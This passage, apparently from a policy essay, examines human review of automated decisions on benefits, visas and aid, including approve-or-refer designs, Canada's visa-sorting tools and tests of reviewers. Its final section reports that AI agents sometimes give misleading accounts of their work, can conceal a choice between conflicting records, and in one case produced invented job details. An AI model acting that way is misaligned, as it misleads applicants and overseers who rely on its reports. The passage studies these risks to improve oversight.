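The experiments and field cases seem to conflict because reviewers in some of them had information the machine lacked. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

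Most of these experiments are older than today's language models. As models improve, there will be more tasks where the AI alone is better, and on this evidence a person who looks at exactly the same data will tend to make the results worse. The later results from Qazi and colleagues are consistent with this and show that the model can also worsen the person's judgment, since the doctors did worst where the model was wrong and they would have known better without it.

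This evidence is less damaging to human review than it appears, for two reasons. The experiments usually give the reviewer and the machine the same information, whereas a caseworker can telephone the applicant. Most of them also score overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. The reviewers in the last row of the table above correct 72 wrong refusals and add 92 wrong approvals, which greatly reduces the harm even though accuracy falls because total errors rise from 80 to 100.

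The supermarket staff in New Zealand were well placed to catch mistakes, because they could compare the pictures with the shopper and do nothing if they were in doubt. The Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could disagree with the machine, but they didn't have the facts they needed to judge whether it was right. Australia's aged-care assessors do have that information, but they aren't allowed to overrule the result.

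These cases suggest that reviewers catch mistakes when they have independent evidence that can reveal the error and when disagreeing is not much harder than agreeing. The radiologists in the mammogram study had such evidence and still followed the machine, so evidence alone may not be enough. But an image needs interpretation, which a suggestion can influence, whereas a payslip showing an income of 900 euros plainly contradicts a record of 2,400. The same caseworker may therefore be very good at correcting an outdated salary but nearly unable to judge whether a 70 per cent risk of default should have been 50 per cent.

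### The reviewer as an excuse

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that if reviewers often fail, rules that require them could do harm. Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on people for tasks that, according to the research, people mostly can't do. Such policies can also make a bad system look acceptable. An agency that can't defend a biased model on its merits can promise that an official will always make the final decision, and critics then argue about the official instead of whether the agency should use the model at all.

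California's privacy regulations come close to the exchange Green describes, because they exempt a company with a qualifying reviewer from providing other protections. Applicants may gain from this if the reviewer is as good as the regulations require, but otherwise they lose those protections and get nothing in return.

Risk scores and human reviewers can each make the other seem legitimate. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a paper on American bail hearings, raises the possibility that risk scores lend legitimacy to the officials who make bail decisions. A judge can say that the score supported his decision, and the court that bought the software can say that the judge decided, so a defendant may get no explanation from either of why he is in jail.

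Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane they had mostly been monitoring. Much of the blame afterwards fell on them.

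People can easily be blamed for a system's mistakes in access decisions. The New Zealand inquiry attributed all nine mistaken approaches to human error, although the software had picked out the wrong shoppers. This was partly fair, because the staff were there to catch such mistakes and, unlike a caseworker with eighty files, had the means to do so. Elish's argument is historical and doesn't show how often this happens in benefits offices, but it gives a reason to consider the responsibility of whoever set the workload before that of the person who signed the letter.

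One reply from Green's critics is that most of the evidence comes from badly designed review. Polish advisers had too many clients and hostile managers, so it is unsurprising that they rarely used the override. Screeners in Allegheny, who have better conditions, do use it. Green can answer that laws are written for ordinary offices, which are more like the Polish ones. He is right, on the evidence so far, that a law should not assume review works, but that evidence falls well short of showing that it can't.

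Another reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, argues that involving people is a normative and political choice, which a society might make even if machines could oversee other machines well. This fits the earlier argument for a hearing, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who always agrees with the machine, because nothing the applicant says could change the result.

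Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and to submit both to public review before it starts. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the people and keep the algorithms. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly proposes that developers and users be required to test human oversight, including whether feedback improves it, and that nobody rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm. Such tests can involve real experts at work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), for instance, is a field experiment in selective college admissions. A benefits office could run a simpler test by slipping 100 refusals it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' normal work, counting how many they catch, and stopping any they miss before the letters go out.

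### Remove the reviewer, or the system?

Weak review doesn't justify full automation, although people sometimes argue that it does. In the example of 1,000 refusals, dropping a review that changes only 1 per cent of results saves the office 2,000 and adds at most 10 wrong refusals, which cost 1,000. But the system makes 80 wrong refusals with or without that review. Its error rate of 8 per cent is far above the 2 per cent that the earlier calculation required for automatic refusal, so the office would still need a safeguard that works.

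Full automation is easier to defend when a reviewer could add nothing, as when a man of 40 applies for a pension that starts at 67, or when a prediction is well calibrated, has low stakes, and rests on the same data the reviewer would see. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that in such cases a reviewer would do harm or make no difference. A better use of the reviewer's time is to audit a sample of decisions and look for groups that the system treats badly, which can't be seen in single files.

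If a refusal depends on facts that someone can check, the evidence favours better review. The Allegheny case shows that staff can find such errors even when the software doesn't warn them. They need access to the records, enough time to contact the applicant, and managers who don't punish disagreement. Most of this costs money, and an office that can't afford it for every proposed refusal could propose fewer refusals.

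That leaves important predictions that no reviewer can check, such as whether a jobseeker is too hard to place to be worth helping. Better working conditions would have made the Polish advisers more willing to disagree, but they probably could not have told a good prediction from a bad one. If the model can't meet the standard for refusing people on its own, and a reviewer can't bring it up to that standard, the office should not use it to refuse anyone. Poland stopped profiling jobseekers in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it.

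Dropping an AI system can also lead to mistakes, because staff go back to deciding alone, and in the experiments people deciding alone did worse on average than people with AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had their own biases, and some of the fair AI's advice reduced them. An office that drops a model should therefore measure its staff's mistakes as carefully as it measured the model's, because otherwise those mistakes may go unrecorded.

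## How can a system help with access decisions without refusing anyone by itself?

An office that distrusts its model can still use it to approve the clear cases and send everyone else to a caseworker, as the school-meals office in the first section does. Formally, the system then refuses nobody, but in practice a lot depends on what happens to the people waiting for a caseworker.

### Approve or refer

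Suppose the woman whose record still showed her old salary had applied to such an office. Her claim would go through these steps:

1. If she leaves out a document, the form stays open and the system tells her what is missing.
2. The system checks each condition against the records. If she meets all of them, it approves the claim at once.
3. If a record is missing, contradicts another record or suggests that she fails a condition, the system refers her to a caseworker. It does not recommend a refusal.
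4. The caseworker approves the claim, asks for more information or refuses it. The software can't send a refusal letter until a named person has entered a decision and the reasons for it.
5. If nobody decides by the deadline, the case moves to a supervisor. Meanwhile an existing payment continues, and a new claimant gets a provisional one.
6. The system also sends caseworkers a small random share of the claims it would have approved, and they judge these from scratch.

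The old salary would have stopped her claim at step 3, and a caseworker could then have asked for a payslip.

Step 5 matters because missed deadlines caused some of the worst automatic refusals. Michigan's software treated an unreturned questionnaire as fraud, and TennCare's ended DiJuana Davis's coverage when she did not answer letters sent to the wrong address. An office can't keep every file open forever, but a caseworker can try phoning the person before closing the file herself. When the office doesn't respond, the applicant can do nothing about it and shouldn't suffer for it. Some provisional payments will go to ineligible people, but under the cost assumptions used earlier, paying is still the better default unless the chance that someone is ineligible exceeds 83 per cent.

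Provisional approval doesn't work everywhere. A border agency can hardly let someone in while it decides whether she will leave again, so she has to wait. If she is travelling to her sister's wedding and the decision comes too late, the delay has the same effect as a refusal.

### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used software to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. The software initially handled only applications from China and India, but since January 2022 it has handled all applications from abroad. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) explains that the system can find a simple application eligible, for example if Canada has approved the person for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then runs security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The system sends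 the other applications to officers according to the applications' complexity, and it never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal.

IRCC reports that the system makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87 per cent faster. That figure covers only one step of the process, so it doesn't show how much sooner people get their visas, or whether officers now make fewer mistakes with the other files. IRCC also has officers fully review a percentage of the files that the system would have found eligible, as in step 6.

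*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the impact assessment that IRCC had to publish for this system. The assessment rates the system at level II. The Canadian directive would allow a machine to decide alone at that level, so IRCC keeps more human involvement than it has to. Officers don't learn the sorting rules or see the system's analysis of a file. The model is a decision tree, a sequence of simple questions that people can read. Outside reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

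Some of the rules come from officers' expertise and others from machine learning. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that can scan past applications to estimate how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. People check such rules before the department uses them. But if officers used to refuse many genuine visitors from some country, few later applicants from there will look like clear approvals. According to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, a parliamentary committee concluded in 2022 that racial bias was one reason Canada approved so few study permits for French-speaking Africans. That finding isn't about visitor visas, and no independent review has yet examined whether the sorting system produces similarly uneven results.

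### Delay and suspicion

The best evidence on delay comes from a related IRCC tool for people in Canada whose spouse or partner sponsors them for permanent residence. This tool also passes an applicant as eligible or sends the file to an officer. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) found that applicants who passed automatically got a final decision after 7.7 months on average, and the others after 9.5 months. IRCC had expected both groups to wait about equally long, because the time saved on simple files would go to the others. Haitian applicants, almost all of whom the tool sent to officers, waited twice as long for a final decision.

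The auditors acknowledge that the referred cases may have been more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained. Canada's yearly targets for new permanent residents also caused delay, because officers finalise a fixed number of applications. If the easy files are ready first, they fill the target, and the difficult ones wait until the next year. IRCC knew that it was leaving these applicants behind and had no plan to change this. The Auditor General also told a parliamentary committee that IRCC did not sufficiently monitor whether the tool produced different results for different groups (Hogan, 2023, *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence*).

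Waiting also creates more work. In over a third of the delayed applications the auditors examined across eight programmes, the applicant's medical examination had expired. Referrals can get lost, too. Of nearly 6,000 files the auditors checked, 57 were assigned to the codes of employees who had left, which delayed them by 4 to 22 months. The system hadn't refused these people, but nobody was going to decide their cases. A deadline like the one in step 5 would have revealed the problem much earlier.

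The second objection is that officers become suspicious of anyone the software did not approve. They have some reason to be. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants are ineligible and the software approves 7,000 people, all of them eligible. The other 3,000 then include all 500, so the ineligible share in the officers' queue rises from 5 to 17 per cent. But five out of six people in the queue are still eligible, and an officer who refuses more readily overlooks this. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) says that officers are trained not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason by itself to refuse a file. The random clear cases from step 6 may also help, if officers can't tell them from the others.

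IRCC has another tool that finds patterns in past fraud and uses them to select applications for further checks. The department says it does not pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide. Immigration lawyers are sceptical. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that officers start looking for reasons to refuse a file once the system has flagged it as high-risk, and that internal figures suggest they spend under two minutes on each application. Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether it played a role. These are the impressions of lawyers who mostly see refused clients, and they don't measure how often suspicion changes a decision. The study by Das and colleagues has a similar limit, because it used Reddit posts by people who couldn't know what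 the software had done. One post describes a traveller with a four-hour layover in Canada who was refused because his C$1,500 was not enough for the stated purpose of the trip. The refusal seems absurd, but the officer may have made it without any influence from the software.

The courts have given applicants little help in finding out what role a tool played in a refusal. The leading cases concern Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows Canadian immigration officers a condensed view of a file and offers ready-made reasons for refusal. In *Mehrara* (2024), an Iranian woman who had been refused a study permit argued that Chinook had restricted the officer's discretion and that nobody had told her how it worked. The Federal Court found nothing unfair in the use of Chinook, but it set the refusal aside because the officer's reasons did not adequately respond to her case, as the International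 Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* discusses later rulings in which speculation about a tool's role was not enough, and one that may require clear evidence. Applicants can hardly produce such evidence without access to the tool, but *Mehrara* shows that an applicant can win without that evidence if the written reasons ignore what she submitted.

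### A queue for aid and flags for food assistance

AllotNet, the humanitarian aid model that may queue people but not reject them, ranks households and proposes a package for each, such as monthly cash for six months, until the budget runs out. A person sets the weights used in the ranking, can veto any proposal and can ask which factors produced it.

This division of labour protects people less than it seems to. *AllotNet* states that its planner ranks packages by how much need they meet per dollar, and that it counts each household's need without multiplying it by the number of people. Closing the same relative gap costs roughly three times as much for eight adults as for two but earns the same score, so large families rank lower. If the money runs out before it reaches them, they get nothing, and a reviewer who sees only the proposed packages may never learn that they applied. Reviewers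 should therefore also see some of the households just below the cut-off. So far the model has learned only from synthetic data. The planner came within 1 per cent of the best possible result by its own measure, but nobody has tested whether reviewers would notice a family that it ranked too low.

In American food assistance, software could help after a caseworker has made a preliminary decision. Some states have an experienced colleague check selected cases before the benefits go out. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to choose what to check. A risk model can rank whole cases by how likely they are to contain an error. A language model can flag a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that differs from the payslip, or the two methods can be combined. In all three, the reviewer decides whether there is an error, and the original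 caseworker corrects it.

This matters to states because from October 2027 they must pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above that level. The combined method brought 26 of them below it, the risk model alone 25 and the AI flags alone 19. Where both of the first two succeeded, the risk model typically took about seven times as much staff time as the combined method.

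The simulation used real payment errors but a hypothetical AI. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in the file, that 80 per cent of its flags would be right, and that a reviewer would take 5 minutes to check each flag and would correct four out of five of the real errors flagged. On these assumptions, 100 flags take 500 minutes to check and lead to 64 corrections, or about 8 minutes per correction. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that, without a flag, a reviewer would need 10 minutes for each part of a file and would correct half of the errors there. If one part in five contains an error, each correction takes 100 minutes. Much of the combined method's advantage therefore follows from the assumptions, although the method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

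The simulation also leaves out wrong refusals, because its data cover only households that received benefits. The official error rate leaves them out too, so it rises when a state overpays a family by $100 but not when the state wrongly turns the family away. A state under pressure to get its rate below 6 per cent might therefore refuse doubtful cases. It could reduce this risk by using the same AI flags on proposed refusals, where a misread payslip does the most harm.

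Automatic approval is harder to justify for requests for government records. A search tool could release files that contain no names and refer the rest to an officer, but it might overlook a witness's address. An office can stop a benefit it approved by mistake, but it can't take back an address it has released. If a wrong approval does as much harm as a wrong refusal, the earlier calculation supports automatic approval only when the chance of a mistake is below 2 per cent. The tool could still sort files and mark sensitive passages, but an officer would have to approve most releases and all refusals.

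### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer should form her own view before she sees the system's analysis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before making their own. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, in which a wrong suggestion misled even experienced radiologists. Canada's officers never see the system's analysis, which avoids the problem but withholds useful information. A possible compromise is to let the reviewer record a provisional decision and then show her any discrepancy the system found. She can then correct her decision if she has missed, for example, an unpaid invoice. A bare risk score is the worst thing to show her, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal demonstrated, because it gives her grounds for suspicion without indicating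 what to check.

The reviewer also needs the original documents. In their daily work, child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught faulty scores partly because they could look up the family's history themselves.

Disagreeing with the system must not be harder or riskier for the reviewer than agreeing with it. In the data-labelling experiment by Beck and colleagues, people disagreed less when disagreeing took extra work. No experiment described here tests what happens when managers punish overrides, though the Polish job centres give a fairly clear idea. An office can use extra work to protect applicants by requiring written reasons for a refusal but only a tick for an approval. This will produce some extra wrong approvals, so the office has to check a sample of approvals too.

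The reasons for a refusal should mention facts about the individual applicant. "Your funds are insufficient for the trip" could apply to thousands of people, but "You have C$1,500 for a four-hour layover" shows the reviewer that the refusal makes no sense. *Mehrara* gives legal support for this requirement. Writing specific reasons plausibly makes reviewers more accurate, but this was not tested in the studies covered here.

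Finally, the reviewer must be able to reach the applicant. The evidence for this is indirect. People improve on a machine mainly when they have information it lacks, and a phone call is often the quickest way to get it. An office could test this fairly easily by having reviewers call a random half of the people they are about to refuse, then comparing how many in each half they still refuse.

### How many reviewers it takes

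Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications a week, refers 30 per cent of them to reviewers and allows 15 minutes for each referral. The 3,000 referrals take 750 hours, so the office needs 20 reviewers working 37.5 hours a week. If reviewers judged all 10,000 applications, the office would need 67 of them.

Twenty reviewers is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody attends a meeting or takes a holiday. If each reviewer spends 30 hours a week on files, the office needs 25. If half the cases also require a phone call that adds 15 minutes, it needs nearly 38. That is still far fewer than 67, so an office that has automated its approvals can review cases properly if it keeps some of the staff time it saved.

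Even a small shortage of reviewers soon creates a long wait. With 18 reviewers each working 37.5 hours a week, the office decides 2,700 of the 3,000 weekly referrals, so the backlog grows by 300 a week. After a year, 15,600 people are waiting, and a new referral waits almost six weeks for review. The average wait for all applicants may still look short because automatic approvals go out within seconds. The office should therefore publish separate waiting times for automatic approvals and referrals.

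Reviewing faster is the cheapest way to clear such a backlog. At two minutes a case, fewer than three people could handle all 3,000 referrals, but they would have little time to read anything or call anyone.

### Testing the reviewers

An office can test whether its reviewers catch mistakes by adding errors to some of the files they review. It picks 100 files of people it knows are eligible and gives each an error that makes the person look ineligible, such as an outdated salary. It then mixes the files into the normal queue and blocks any refusal letters that result. Reviewing the 100 files takes 25 hours, less than one reviewer's working week.

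If the reviewers catch 60 of the 100, their true rate for errors of this kind is probably between about 50 and 70 per cent. This is the usual 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100), or about 0.60 ± 0.10. If 300 of the week's real referrals contain such an error, the reviewers wrongly refuse between about 90 and 150 people that week. Planting four times as many files would halve the width of the range, to between about 55 and 65 per cent.

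A test this small gives only a rough estimate for any particular group. If 20 of the planted files belong to people with foreign names and the reviewers catch 12, the rate is again 60 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent. An office that suspects discrimination should plant pairs of files that differ only in the name.

The test should also include some people who really are ineligible. A reviewer who approves everyone would catch all 100 planted errors, and only her approval of ineligible people would show that she isn't judging the cases. Reviewers will probably learn that tests take place, which may make them more careful, and real mistakes may be harder to spot than invented ones. The test is therefore more likely to overstate how well reviewers catch errors than to understate it.

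### What to monitor, and when to stop

The figures that offices usually collect are easier to obtain than a planted-error test, but they show less.

| Figure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | The most mistakes that reviewers could have corrected | Whether the changes were right |
| Overturn rate on appeal | Which mistakes applicants manage to prove | Mistakes that nobody appealed |
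| Minutes per case | That reviewers had too little time to read the file | That they used the time well |
| Share of planted errors caught | How well reviewers find that kind of error | How common it is in real files |
| Referrals and waiting times by group | Who bears the delay | Whether their cases were more complex |

An approve-or-refer system recommends no refusals, so reviewers have none to override. The closest equivalent to an override rate is the share of referred people whom reviewers approve. If that share falls to 5 per cent, either the system has become extremely good at finding ineligible people or reviewers are treating referral as a reason to refuse. A second reviewer could find out which by reassessing a random sample of the refusals without seeing the first decision.

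An office should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because by the time a problem appears, it will have a backlog and a reason to carry on. Suppose it requires reviewers to catch 80 per cent of planted errors. If they catch 60 of 100, the whole plausible range for their true catch rate is below the standard, and the office should hold its refusals of that kind until it has fixed the review. If they catch 76, the range is about 68 to 84 per cent, which includes the standard, so the office should test more files before deciding. Other good reasons to stop are a faulty data source, a sudden rise in referrals from one group, or a queue that has passed its deadline.

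Stopping the whole system when one part fails could make matters worse. If the office switched off its automatic approvals, the 20 reviewers would have 2,500 hours of work a week instead of 750, and eligible people would wait for months. If the reviewers are failing, the office should suspend refusals and keep the automatic approvals running. If the approvals are wrong, it should send only the affected type of case to a person. If a register is faulty, the software should stop using it, and the office should reopen the refusals that relied on it.

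### AI agents that handle the whole file

In the designs described so far, the software does one task and a person can see where that task ends. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, could do nearly all of a caseworker's job. It might read the application, search the registers, write to the applicant for documents, calculate the benefit and draft the decision. A person would then approve or reject the draft.

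By then it may be too late to judge the case. Suppose the agent finds two people with the applicant's name in the income register and picks the wrong one. It writes "income verified: 2,400 euros", and the rest of the file is consistent with that figure. Even a careful reviewer will find nothing wrong, because the draft doesn't mention that the agent chose between two people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing an AI system's output can't reliably catch its errors, and that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. New Canadian Media cites a Toronto Star report that Canada refused a woman permanent residence after a review that used generative AI included invented details of her job duties. IRCC says its officers may not use such tools to decide applications.

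Asking a person to approve every step doesn't solve this. If an agent takes 40 steps in each of the 3,000 referred cases, the 20 reviewers have to approve 120,000 steps a week, which gives them about 22 seconds for each even if they do nothing else. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who get repeated requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Their evidence comes largely from programmers and other computer users, but there is little reason to think caseworkers would be more patient.

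A person should therefore step in at the few points where the agent could rule out a result that might help the applicant. These are when the agent chooses between conflicting records, when it decides that a document doesn't count, and when the applicant hasn't answered a request, since closing the file then would be an automatic refusal. The reviewer should see the original documents and messages, not the agent's summary. The agent can do the rest alone, including approving a claim when the records agree.

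Agents may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Mitchell and colleagues draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator has when she must take over. Approve-or-refer has a mild form of this problem, because new caseworkers never see the ordinary files that their older colleagues learned the job from. With an agent, they might not even learn how to search a register. The random clear cases from step 6 could give them some practice if they work through these files from the beginning, without the agent's notes.
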